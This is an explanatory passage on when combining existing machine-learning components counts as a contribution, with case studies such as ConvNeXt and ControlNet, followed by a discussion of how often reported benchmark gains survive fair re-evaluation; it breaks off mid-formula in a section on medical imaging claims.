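The 2025 track presented 93 papers and artworks. Elliott (2026), in *Embodying AI at NeurIPS 2025*, highlights *Assembloid Agency* by Jenn Leung and Chloe Loewith, which connects living neurons grown on a chip to a three-dimensional game world. It uses an open-source plugin for Unreal Engine, a widely used program for building video games.

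The project has a good case for being research if it is judged as a tool. It gives other artists a way to link cultured neurons to a game, and they can test it because the code is public. The case would fail if the plugin worked only with one laboratory's equipment, or if an existing program already made the same link. If a competent programmer could have connected the two systems by following their manuals, building the plugin was skilled engineering and not R&D.

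The title suggests a stronger claim, that the neurons themselves act in the game. Watching the screen can't settle this, because a game engine can make almost any signal look purposeful. An experiment could run the same game world with live neurons that receive feedback from the game, with a recording of their earlier activity, and with random pulses at the same average rate. If the movements looked equally purposeful in all three, the apparent agency would come from the rules of the game. If only the live neurons adjusted when the world changed, their behavior would need a neuroscientific explanation.

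For the REF, the artists would need to state what they investigated and what they now understand, but they would not need that experiment. "The work raises questions about agency" would describe its theme but not an insight. An example of an insight would be that visitors kept attributing intentions to the movements after learning that the pulses were random. Another artist could build on that or show that it was wrong.

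## When is a combination of known components a contribution?

*When Peer Review Goes Nuclear*, a post by a user named root on a forum about peer review in computer science, describes the reviews of UltraLightUNet, a network submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations. The network, which marks out regions in medical scans, is a small U-Net with filters of several sizes and an attention mechanism. One reviewer found it almost identical to an earlier network by the same group. Another complained that adding one more familiar module was not much of an idea. The designers replied that, unlike earlier work, theirs allowed filters of equal or different sizes, but the reviewers still recommended a strong rejection. Chinese researchers discussing the case online called the paper a "stitching monster".

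Written out as an argument, the complaint has three premises:

- Every component already existed.
- Combining them took no insight.
- The result teaches nothing beyond itself.

The conclusion is that the paper contributes nothing.

The components usually existed already, but this is weak evidence against a contribution. It was largely true of the 2016 colorizers and of neural style transfer. Established facts can also be worth combining. The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel applied a set of reviewing criteria to a paper that rested on two such facts, and judged it worthwhile because it presented them from a new perspective and tested that perspective in experiments.

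Readers can't observe the researchers' thinking, so they can't tell whether a combination took insight. Whether it did also matters less than it seems. He, Wang and Hopcroft's main step was to run style transfer on an untrained network. Anyone could have suggested that, but the result undermined part of the explanation for why style transfer works.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that readers can learn nothing from the result beyond the result itself. If so, a clever combination adds hardly more to knowledge than a dull one. But if readers can learn something more, the paper has contributed something, however easily the researchers arrived at it. Even a paper that adds very little to knowledge may let people do something they could not do before.

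### Black's defense of simple ideas

In *Novelty in Science* (2022), an essay for reviewers, the computer vision researcher Michael Black argues that they regularly mistake complexity, difficulty and technicality for novelty. One typical complaint is that a paper changes a single term in the loss and keeps everything else from earlier work. Black replies that the change is new by definition if nobody had thought of it before, and that the insight was to see that a small change could have a large effect.

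Black also thinks that replacing one part of an existing network is better science than inventing a whole new network to look sophisticated. If only one part has changed, readers know where to look for the cause of an improvement. Reviewers who reward complexity discourage such simple changes, and Black's students have suggested making ideas look more complicated so that reviewers will value them. Trevor Darrell, another vision researcher, made a similar complaint to CVPR Daily in 2020. He proposed dropping the absolute requirement for novelty, so that people would get more credit for repeating an existing idea with an important twist.

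In another review that Black considers typical, the reviewer calls an idea obvious because it just combines two well-known ones. Good ideas often seem obvious once someone has explained them, so Black wants reviewers to judge an idea's novelty by what was known before it existed. Black's own early work connected robust statistics, which limits the influence of extreme values, with Markov random fields, which model how neighboring pixels depend on each other. Both were well established, but nobody had combined them. Robust methods are now so common in computer vision that the connection no longer seems new.

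This is a good reply to a reviewer who calls an idea obvious only because it is now easy to understand, but it does not show that every untried combination is insightful. Suppose a field has 30 known modules. A short program could list the 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three they form. Nobody has tried most of these, so most would be novel in Black's sense. Some remain untried because nobody saw the connection, but many others do because anyone who thought of them expected an unremarkable result.

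Black partly anticipates this problem, granting that a simple idea can be trivial but suggesting that one that beats the state of the art most likely isn't. This is a weak safeguard, because a group that tries all 435 pairs will probably find one that beats the record by luck. Gains that looked solid have sometimes disappeared on re-evaluation. The improvement may also come from longer training rather than the combination.

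A fairer test would be for an editor to describe the combination and the scores of its parts to ten competent researchers in the field, withhold the final result, and ask them to predict it. Hindsight can't distort their predictions because they don't know the outcome. If most of them came close, the result was predictable, whoever had the idea first. If they were far off or disagreed widely, the field learned something from the experiment. The test measures how informative the result is, but Black could rightly object that it doesn't measure how creative the idea was, since a brilliant connection may make its own result easy to predict once someone has proposed it.

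### The patent test for combinations

Patent law has a well-developed test for combinations. The US statute, as quoted in Patently-O's *KSR Int'l v. Teleflex* (2007), bars a patent on any invention that someone with ordinary skill in the field would have found obvious "at the time the invention was made". Both Black and the statute judge an idea from a point in the past, but only the statute specifies whose judgment counts.

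The leading patent case on combinations is *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), in which Teleflex sued a competitor over a patent that joined an adjustable car pedal to an electronic throttle control. The appeals court had refused to call a combination obvious without some proven teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the earlier inventions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected such a rigid rule. In machine learning, the appeals court's rule would be like asking a reviewer to find an earlier paper that recommended joining the two modules. The Supreme Court also criticized the appeals court's narrow approach to hindsight, according to a summary by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency (2020).

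According to the Court's opinion, joining known parts in a known way will probably count as obvious if it does "no more than yield predictable results". Orange Book Blog (2007) noted that the Court did not require "synergism", a standard from a 1976 case, so an inventor does not always have to show that the parts achieve more together than separately. Predictability still counts heavily against a patent. The British tax advice on R&D sets a similar test.

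A reviewer who applied the patent test to a colorizer would probably call it obvious if its known loss and known network each improved the score a little and together improved it by about the sum. The colorizer could still be published, because the test exists to limit monopolies, which let patent owners stop others from using an invention. The Court objected that a patent that only unites old elements takes existing knowledge away from other skilled people. It also held that exclusive rights over ordinary innovation might stifle progress.

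Unlike a patent, a paper doesn't stop anyone from using the method. If its result is predictable, it takes up some of readers' and reviewers' time, and at a selective conference it may take the place of a better paper. That is a reason to have a threshold for publication, but not to copy the one for patents. A predictable result can be worth publishing if many people rely on the prediction and nobody has checked it. A failed combination can be worth publishing too. Nobody would want to patent the finding that two popular techniques cancel each other out, but publishing it could save other groups weeks of work.

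### When the whole exceeds the sum

Suppose a baseline scores 80.0. Adding component A alone raises the score to 81.0, and adding component B alone raises it to 81.5. If the gains add up, a system with both components should score 80.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 82.5.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| With A | 81.0 | 82.5 if the gains add up |

If the joint system does score 82.5, the experiment has shown that the two improvements are compatible. That may be useful, but it is what most people would have guessed. If the joint system scores 85.0, the separate gains leave 2.5 points to explain. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction:

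interaction = (A and B) − (A alone) − (B alone) + baseline = 85.0 − 81.0 − 81.5 + 80.0 = 2.5.

Under another reasonable definition of a mere sum, each component removes a fixed share of the errors. The baseline gets 20% of cases wrong, A removes 5% of those errors and B removes 7.5%. Together they should leave 20 × 0.95 × 0.925, or about 17.6%, for a score of 82.4. A score of 85.0 is higher than expected under either definition. When the difference is smaller, the choice of definition can determine whether the components seem to interact at all.

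Random variation affects the interaction more than an ordinary comparison because the interaction combines four results instead of two. If each training run varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.7 for the difference between two runs and 1.0 for the interaction. An interaction of 2.5 from single runs would then suggest a real effect, but the runs would need to be repeated.

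Many papers report an ablation that needs fewer runs, in which the researchers start from the full system and remove one component at a time. In this example, removing A lowers the score from 85.0 to 81.5, and removing B lowers it to 81.0. A appears to be worth 3.5 points and B 4.0, for a total of 7.5, but the full system is only 5.0 points better than the baseline because this total counts the interaction between A and B twice. A reader can't detect this without the baseline, because the same three results would fit a simple sum exactly if the baseline had scored 77.5 instead of 80.0.

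Removing one component at a time can also hide a real benefit. Suppose components A and B do the same job, so that each alone raises the score from 80.0 to 84.0 and the two together raise it to 84.2. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.2 points, which makes both look nearly useless, but removing both lowers it by 4.2 points.

Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. Two components need four systems, five need 32, and ten need 1,024. Researchers can usually test only the pair their explanation is about. If they think B works only because A keeps training stable, they should test A and B in all four combinations and leave the other components fixed. An interaction shows that the effect of one component depends on the other, but finding out why takes another experiment.

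### ConvNeXt: old parts, one at a time

ConvNeXt is an object-recognition network that its designers built entirely from existing ideas. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao, Darrell and colleagues wanted to know why Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides small filters across a picture, while a Transformer relies on attention. The Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to local windows of the picture, had won the Marr Prize for best paper at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), according to the IEEE Computer Society. Many researchers credited attention for the success of such models, but they were usually comparing whole systems that also differed in training and in many design details.

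Liu and colleagues started with a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures that each version classified correctly. These percentages are averages of three training runs, except those for the original ResNet and Swin. The last column shows how many billions of operations each version needs to process one picture.

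| Change | Accuracy | Difference | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.13 | | 4.09 |
| Modern training recipe | 78.82 | +2.69 | 4.09 |
| Layers distributed as in Swin | 79.36 | +0.54 | 4.53 |
| Picture cut into patches at the start | 79.51 | +0.15 | 4.42 |
| Each filter limited to one channel | 78.28 | −1.23 | 2.35 |
| More channels | 80.50 | +2.22 | 5.27 |
| Blocks widest in the middle | 80.64 | +0.14 | 4.64 |
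| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.92 | −0.72 | 4.07 |
| Larger filters (7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3) | 80.57 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Different activation function | 80.62 | +0.05 | 4.15 |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.27 | +0.65 | 4.15 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.41 | +0.14 | 4.15 |
| Different kind of normalization | 81.47 | +0.06 | 4.46 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 81.97 | +0.50 | 4.49 |
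| Swin Transformer, for comparison | 81.30 | | 4.50 |

The largest single gain came from a new training recipe, before any change to the network itself. The network was trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, with a newer optimizer and stronger random alterations of the images. This added 2.69 points, or 46% of the total gain of 5.84, and closed about half of the original 5.17-point gap between ResNet and Swin. A paper that compared a newly trained Transformer with the old ResNet score would have credited the Transformer with an improvement that the new recipe also gives ResNet.

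The design changes added the remaining 3.15 points. Several of them make sense only in pairs. Limiting each filter to one channel (one of the feature maps inside the network) lowered accuracy by 1.23 points but nearly halved the computation. Liu and colleagues used the saved computation, and somewhat more, to add channels, and the two steps together raised accuracy by 0.99 points. Moving the filters to the start of each block also lowered accuracy, and enlarging them then recovered most of the loss. Judged alone, the enlargement appears to add 0.65 points, but the two steps together left accuracy practically unchanged and reduced computation by about 11%.

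The last step shows the clearest dependence. When Liu and colleagues first added separate layers to shrink the picture, training failed. It succeeded after they added normalization layers wherever the picture changed size. Anyone who had tried the shrinking layers alone would have rejected them.

The table follows a single path from ResNet to ConvNeXt, so the size of each gain depends on the order of the steps. In the earlier example with an interaction, A seems to be worth 1.0 point if the researchers add it first and 3.5 if they add it second. Twelve design changes allow 4,096 possible networks, and Liu and colleagues report only a few. Some differences are also no larger than chance variation. The standard deviations between runs range from 0.02 to 0.18, enough to account for the 0.05-point difference from the new activation function.

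Liu and colleagues repeated the steps on a larger network, where the training recipe accounted for 2.94 of the 5.40 points gained. Widening the middle of each block, which had hardly mattered in the small network, added 0.79 points. ConvNeXt finished at 83.60 and Swin at 83.50. These results support the main conclusion, but they also suggest that a component's value may depend on the size of the network.

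Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of ConvNeXt's design choices was new. Other researchers had studied each of them separately over the previous decade, but not together. *Rock Classification Based on Residual Networks* (2024) likewise describes ConvNeXt as using only existing structures and methods. The result is still informative because it shows that a network can match Swin on ImageNet without attention, so attention isn't necessary for that level of accuracy. This doesn't show that attention is useless, and Liu and colleagues expect Transformers to be more flexible for tasks that combine images with other kinds of data.

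### ControlNet: connections that start at zero

ControlNet lets people guide an image generator with a sketch, an edge map or a pose skeleton. The exact position of a dancer's arms, for example, is hard to describe in words but easy to draw. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) added this control to Stable Diffusion in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Datasets of poses or depth maps typically contain about 100,000 images, roughly 50,000 times fewer than the collection used for Stable Diffusion. Continuing to train the whole generator on so few images would have risked erasing much of what it had learned.

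The method leaves the original generator unchanged and makes a trainable copy of its first half and middle. The copy receives the sketch, and the program adds its output to that of the original. For one block of the network,

output = *F*(*x*) + *Z*₂(*F*′(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*))).

Here *x* is the input to the block, *c* is the encoded sketch, *F* is the original block and *F*′ is its copy. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are "zero convolutions", layers that multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant. These weights and constants all start at zero, so initially the second term is zero and the system produces the same pictures as the original generator.

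A layer whose weights all start at zero can still learn, as the supplement to Zhang, Rao and Agrawala's paper explains. Consider an example with one weight. Let the layer compute *w* × *h*, where *h* = 2 comes from the copy and *w* = 0. Suppose that raising the output by one unit would lower the loss by one unit. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is then −1 × *h* = −2, so with a step size of 0.1, training changes *w* from 0 to 0.2. The slope with respect to *h* is −1 × *w*, which is 0 at first and −0.2 after that step. The layer therefore learns first, and the copy begins to learn once *w* is no longer zero. If the layer started with random weights, it would feed noise into a working generator from the beginning.

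These parts had precedents too. Earlier methods had frozen a network and trained a side branch, and earlier code for diffusion models had set the weights of some layers to zero. The case for a contribution rests on whether the trainable copy and the zero connections depend on each other. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala replaced the zeros with random weights and report that performance fell to about the level of ControlNet-lite, which uses simple new layers instead of the copy. They infer that noise destroys what the copy inherited from the original. If so, the two parts interact, because the copy is of little use without the zero connections.

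Their supplement contains all four versions needed to test this: both parts, the copy without zero connections, zero connections without the copy, and neither. But it presents the results only as example pictures, so readers can't calculate the interaction between the two parts. The pictures show outputs for a scribbled house, bedroom and flower with four kinds of text prompt, including no prompt. Measuring how closely a few hundred random outputs from each version follow their sketches would answer the question.

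The scores Zhang, Rao and Agrawala report slightly favor the full system over ControlNet-lite. Twelve people ranked results for 20 sketches from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. In another test, a program outlined the objects in generated pictures, and the researchers measured how well these outlines overlapped with the ones they had specified. The same program scores 0.58 on real photographs.

| Method | Picture quality | Faithfulness to the sketch | Overlap of outlines | FID |
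|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITI, an earlier method | 1.10 ± 0.05 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 0.26 ± 0.16 | 19.74 |
| ControlNet-lite | 3.93 ± 0.59 | 4.09 ± 0.46 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 17.92 |
| ControlNet | 4.22 ± 0.43 | 4.28 ± 0.45 | 0.35 ± 0.14 | 15.27 |

Stable Diffusion without outlines has an FID of 6.09, which is much better than ControlNet's. As the supplement notes, a control that had no effect on the generator would get the same score. FID therefore can't be the only measure of a method whose purpose is control.

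A comparison with an industrial model gives stronger evidence of a new capability. The company behind Stable Diffusion had trained a version that follows depth maps, using more than 12 million pictures and thousands of hours on a large computing cluster. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala trained a ControlNet for the same purpose in five days, using 200,000 pictures and one graphics card. After studying labeled examples, 12 people tried to tell which of the two models had made each of 200 pictures. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This shows that a small group could now build something that had recently required a large company, though it does not prove that the two models are equally good.

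Unexpectedly, the network learned to follow a sketch suddenly rather than gradually. In one training run, its output did not follow the drawing of an apple for thousands of steps, then began to do so at about step 6,100. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala report this behavior but do not establish its cause, leaving that question to other researchers.

ControlNet won a Marr Prize in October 2023, according to HKUST, where Anyi Rao now works. Other groups soon reused the method. *Ultrasound Image Generation using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) uses outlines of anatomical regions as the control, so a user can generate several ultrasound images with the same layout. Li and colleagues compared a colorizer built on ControlNet with others in their user study. However, *OmniControlNet* (2024) points out that each type of control needs its own trained ControlNet, and tries to replace them with a single model.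 The reuse shows that the method works outside the laboratory that invented it, though neither reuse nor a prize can confirm the explanation of the zero connections.

### Recombination across the sciences

ConvNeXt and ControlNet are known successes, so they can't show how often combinations turn out well. The best-known large-scale study of combinations in science is *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), in which Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues analyzed 17.9 million articles from all fields. They treated a paper's reference list as a record of the knowledge it combines, so a paper that cites one article from a chemistry journal and one from a psychology journal counts as combining those two journals.

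To find out which pairs were unusual, they compared the real citations with randomized ones. A program shuffled the links between papers but kept the number of citations to and from each paper. For every pair of journals, Uzzi and colleagues then calculated

*z* = (observed number − average number after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

A positive *z* means that the pair is more common than expected by chance, and a negative *z* means that it is less common. They gave each paper two scores. The first is the median *z* of its pairs, which measures how conventional the paper is overall. The second is the 10th-percentile *z*, which shows whether the paper contains some unusual pairs. They counted a negative value on the second score as novel.

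Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% had a negative median, although about 41% had some unusual pairs by this definition. Uzzi and colleagues then counted "hits", papers in the top 5% by citations over eight years. These are the numbers of hits per 100 papers published between 1990 and 2000:

| | No unusual pairs | Some unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |
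| More conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Papers that were mainly conventional but contained some unusual pairs were the most successful, becoming hits almost twice as often as papers in general. Uzzi and colleagues found similar patterns across decades and in most of the fields they examined. This seems to favor modest recombination, in which researchers stay close to established work and bring in something from outside.

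However, the table doesn't show that the mixture has a special effect. Unusual pairs add 3.28 hits to the lowest figure, 2.05, and conventionality adds 3.77. Adding both to 2.05 gives 9.10 hits, and the actual figure is 9.11. Unusual pairs and conventionality each go with more citations, but on this scale they don't interact.

The study also can't show that unusual combinations cause success. Ambitious or well-funded groups may be more likely both to cite distant journals and to attract citations. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers. Larger teams also received more citations at nearly every level of novelty and conventionality.

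Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, questioned whether such scores measure novelty at all. They examined 230,854 articles from eight physics journals, using a detailed classification of physics topics in place of journal names. Their main finding was that Uzzi and colleagues' score largely overlaps with standard measures of interdisciplinarity. They also tested Wang and colleagues' score, which counts pairs that appear together for the first time, and found that it depended mostly on the structure of the citation network and not on the individual articles. The two scores often identified different articles as novel, and both missed some articles that had led to Nobel Prizes or that experts considered groundbreaking.

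Fontana and colleagues trace the problem to confusing what researchers combine with how they combine it. Butane and isobutane both have four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, but they differ in structure and behave differently. Similarly, two papers can draw on the same fields and report very different discoveries. A reference list shows which fields a paper draws on, but not how it combines them. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend looking for novelty in the content of papers. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders* (2023) partly does this by modeling which medical subject terms and patent classes occur together, as well as which journals.

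The objection is especially serious for computer vision. A paper that adds one more module to a U-Net and a paper that explains why the module works may cite work from the same few conferences, so Uzzi and colleagues' method would give them similar scores. The large studies suggest that building mostly on familiar work is normal and compatible with great influence, but they can't help a reviewer decide whether a particular colorizer is a contribution.

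### Criteria for a particular paper

A reviewer can ask for evidence of four things, and conferences' own instructions sometimes allow for new combinations of this kind.

| Criterion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An explained choice | The researchers give a reason for joining these components and test something that the reason predicts. | The reason would fit any result. |
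| An unexpected result | The outcome differs from what the separate results would lead experts to predict. | The baseline does as well after equally careful training. |
| A transferable lesson | The effect appears again with another network, dataset or task. | The effect disappears when a minor detail changes. |
| A new capability | People can do something that was impossible before or far more expensive. | An existing tool does it as well at the same cost. |

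No paper needs all four, but explaining a choice is not enough unless the researchers test the explanation, because it is easy to invent a reason after seeing a good score. The diagnosis behind the old-film colorizer was stronger because it led to a testable prediction about dark reds.

Transfer is often the easiest of the four to test. Liu and colleagues put ConvNeXt's block into a different kind of network that keeps the picture at the same resolution throughout, and compared it with a standard Transformer at three sizes. The network with ConvNeXt's block scored 79.7, 82.0 and 82.6, and the Transformer scored 79.8, 81.8 and 82.6. The block evidently did not depend on the layout that its designers had copied from Swin. Cohen proposes a similar standard for science in general, with the emphasis on predictive power instead of novelty. For a combination of components, this would mean asking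 whether the paper helps other researchers predict what will happen when they use the same parts elsewhere.

UltraLightUNet could meet these criteria without any new modules. Its designers claimed that being able to choose equal or different filter sizes was important. To test this, they could predict which kinds of scan should benefit from each choice, then compare the two on several kinds while keeping everything else fixed. They also claimed that the network needs very little computation. If a clinic could run it on a portable scanner that can't handle earlier networks of similar accuracy, that would be a new capability.

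## How many reported gains on standard benchmarks are real?

If one filter setting in UltraLightUNet scored half a point higher than another, its designers would still have to find out whether the difference was real. The same doubt applies to almost every results table. A higher score doesn't by itself show that the new idea caused it or that the idea would also help on similar tasks, though Woods (2018) points out in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* that a paper reporting a benchmark win implies both.

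Nobody knows what share of reported gains in computer vision is real. But when researchers in several fields reran published comparisons under more equal conditions, many of the gains shrank and some disappeared.

### How a table can show progress that did not happen

Suppose a new network scores 82 on a benchmark where an older one scored 80. Researchers often spend weeks adjusting the settings of their own network but copy a competitor's score from an old paper. The older network might also have reached 82 if they had adjusted its settings as carefully.

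Better training may also explain the difference, as it did for nearly half of ConvNeXt's gain over the original ResNet.

Luck also affects scores. A network usually starts from random weights and processes its training pictures in random order. A number called the seed controls these choices, and two seeds can give noticeably different scores.

Researchers can also use a test set too often. If they try 50 settings and keep the one with the best test score, they have partly fitted the network to those pictures. They can avoid this by choosing settings on a separate validation set and using the test set only at the end.

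Finally, the benchmark may be faulty. Labels may be wrong, or test pictures may also appear in the training set. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) show in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that copies of the same dataset can also differ. Several versions of Iris, a widely used table of flower measurements, circulated for years. The petal length of the 90th flower is 4 in one version and 5 in another, so published scores on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

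These problems extend beyond computer vision. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) cite a 2021 review by Liao and colleagues that found similar complaints in fields from language processing to recommender systems.

### How far luck can put a method ahead

Suppose 20 groups each propose a method, all 20 methods are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead of the best method over the average is therefore

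1.87 × 0.3 = 0.56 points.

The highest of the 20 scores would be more than half a point above the average, even though no method is better than any other. Its expected lead over the second-highest score is only about 0.14 points.

If the groups publish one after another, chance also produces what looks like a history of progress. The second method has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. After the first paper, the expected number of new records is

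1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 2.6.

A record score can only rise, so anyone who follows the state of the art would see two or three increases and no decreases.

A single group can get a similar advantage by running its method ten times and reporting the best run. With the same standard deviation, that run should be about 0.46 points above the method's average. If the competitor's score comes from one ordinary run, the comparison is biased toward the group's method regardless of its design.

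This example is extreme because real methods are seldom exactly equal. Chance also can't plausibly explain a 5-point lead when the standard deviation is 0.3. But the amount of variation differs greatly between benchmarks, so a half-point gain can be solid evidence on one and meaningless on another. The ConvNeXt runs on ImageNet varied by at most 0.18 points, while some networks for satellite images vary by more than 2.

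### Metric learning and adversarial networks

Metric learning trains a network to place pictures of the same kind of thing close together and other pictures far apart, which is useful for image search. Its two classic loss functions date from 2006. The contrastive loss works on pairs of pictures and the triplet loss on groups of three. Later papers often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

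In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced much of this apparent progress to weak baselines. Most papers kept citing low scores for the old losses instead of running them properly. Some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs as there were pictures in a batch, which would mean 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The code also set the triplet loss's margin, the required gap between matching and non-matching pictures, to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

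Other papers changed the network along with the loss. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet already found a matching bird 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet, an older design. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its ResNet-50 results with those of methods built on GoogleNet and claimed a huge improvement. A 2019 paper did not mention an adjustment in its code that, according to a code comment, was worth about 2 points. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the highest test accuracy measured during training.

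Musgrave and colleagues then compared 14 methods, using the same network and processing the pictures the same way for each. They chose each method's settings through 50 rounds of automatic search, without using the test classes, and then trained ten times with the best settings. The table gives the percentage of test pictures whose nearest neighbor belonged to the right class, for six of the methods and for the network before metric learning.

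| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

The contrastive loss scored highest of all 14 methods on birds. CosFace and ArcFace, the leaders on cars and products, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

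Some of the progress was real. On the cars dataset, CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points, far more than the margins of error of about half a point. But that is a relative gain of less than 5%, while papers had claimed gains of more than 100%. Testing all methods under the same conditions can also be unfair to some of them. FastAP did poorly on the birds dataset with batches of 32 images but caught up with the other methods when Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 256.

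They also argue that if a paper explains a gain that does not exist, the explanation must be wrong. This goes slightly too far, because the proposed mechanism might exist but be too weak to matter, although the score is no longer evidence for the mechanism.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) had reached a similar conclusion about generative adversarial networks (GANs), the kind of image generator that pix2pix builds on. With enough tuning and random restarts, most versions reached similar scores. No version they tested consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early design. They suggest that reported improvements may come more from extra computation and tuning than from new algorithms.

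Even so, the versions may not be equally useful. If one reaches a given score after 5 attempts and another needs 100, most people should choose the one that needs 5. A fair comparison would show how high each version scores after a given number of attempts. A table of best scores omits this and favors whichever group could run the most attempts.

### Change detection in satellite images

Change detection compares two aerial or satellite images of the same place and marks what has changed, such as new or damaged buildings. New networks for the task appear almost weekly. In *A Change Detection Reality Check*, Corley, Robinson and Ortiz (2024) tested whether these networks outperformed the U-Net, a general-purpose design from 2015.

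One of the two benchmarks Corley and colleagues used, WHU-CD, is a pair of very large aerial images, which researchers cut into small squares. Many papers relied on a version that another group had cut up and split into training and test sets. Because of a bug in that group's code, about 85% of the test squares were also in the training set, so a network could do well by memorizing them. Corley and colleagues returned to the original split and trained each network with ten different seeds. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that really changed with the share of changed pixels that the network found. A perfect score is 100.

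| Network | Average F1 (± standard deviation) | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| BIT | 72.67 ± 2.69 | 77.68 |
| ChangeFormer | 75.65 ± 1.58 | 77.75 |
| TinyCD | 78.53 ± 1.28 | 78.53 |
| U-Net | 81.85 ± 1.32 | 84.17 |

(The paper gives TinyCD the same figure for its average and its best run, which must be a mistake, since the runs varied.)

ChangeFormer scored 3 points higher than BIT on average across runs. But BIT's best run was 5 points above its own average, which put it 2 points above ChangeFormer's average. A researcher who chose which run to report could have put either network ahead.

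The U-Net's lead is too large to be explained by random seeds. But Corley and colleagues gave it a pretrained ResNet-50 as its first half, while BIT had the smaller ResNet-18, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the design either.

The evidence for the U-Net is weaker on the other benchmark, LEVIR-CD. Here Corley and colleagues took the competing networks' scores from published papers, a practice they criticize in others. Their best U-Net variant reached 90.46 in the best of its ten runs. That beat seven of the eleven published networks, but the strongest, ChangerEx, scored 91.77. The U-Net is clearly competitive, but these results don't show that a decade of specialized designs brought no improvement.

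Results on LEVIR-CD also show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new method's gains. Papers in this field often compare their methods with small networks from 2018 that have no pretrained parts. One of these, FC-Siam-Conc, has a published score of 83.69, but it scored 90.41 when Corley and colleagues rebuilt the same idea as a standard U-Net with a pretrained ResNet-50. The rebuilt version reduces ChangerEx's lead from 8.1 points to 1.4.

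In *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (August 2026), Tomanič, Baudhuin and colleagues ran a larger comparison of ten networks on ten datasets, using the same training procedure for all. They trained every network from random weights and, where possible, again with parts pretrained on ImageNet. The scores below, averaged over the ten datasets, measure how well the marked areas overlap with the correct ones. A perfect score is 1.

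| Network | Year | Random weights | Pretrained parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCRNN | 2020 | 0.739 | 0.780 |
| ChangeViT | 2026 | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| U-Net with two inputs | 2018 | 0.722 | 0.793 |
| CGNet | 2023 | 0.703 | 0.664 |
| HRNet with two inputs | 2019 | 0.681 | 0.766 |

The U-Net came first overall and on seven of the ten datasets when it used pretrained parts, but third when trained from random weights. Pretraining raised its score by 0.071, about four times the gap between first and third place without pretraining. The U-Net's ranking therefore depended on how the networks began training, and a paper that pretrained only its own network would have a large advantage.

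Tomanič and colleagues ran each combination only once and used the same settings for every network. They acknowledge that this may have hurt sensitive designs. CGNet's training was unstable, so its drop in performance with pretrained parts may come from bad runs or unsuitable settings. The benchmark is good evidence that an old design remains hard to beat, but it can't reliably rank networks with similar scores.

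### Claims of outperformance in medical imaging

Re-evaluations usually begin in fields where somebody already suspects a problem, so they can't show how common false gains are. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) come closer to a representative figure in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*. They examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, on classifying medical images or segmenting them (outlining regions such as organs and tumors).

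More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others and printed the best score in bold. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median lead over the runner-up was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper with enough data, the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner. For classification, this depends on the images that only one of the two networks gets right. If the winner alone is right on *x*₁ of *n* images and the runner-up alone on *x*₂, their method assigns the true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ the distribution

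(*p*₁, *p*₂, rest) ~ Dirichlet(*x*₁ + 1, *x*₂ + 1, *n* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)

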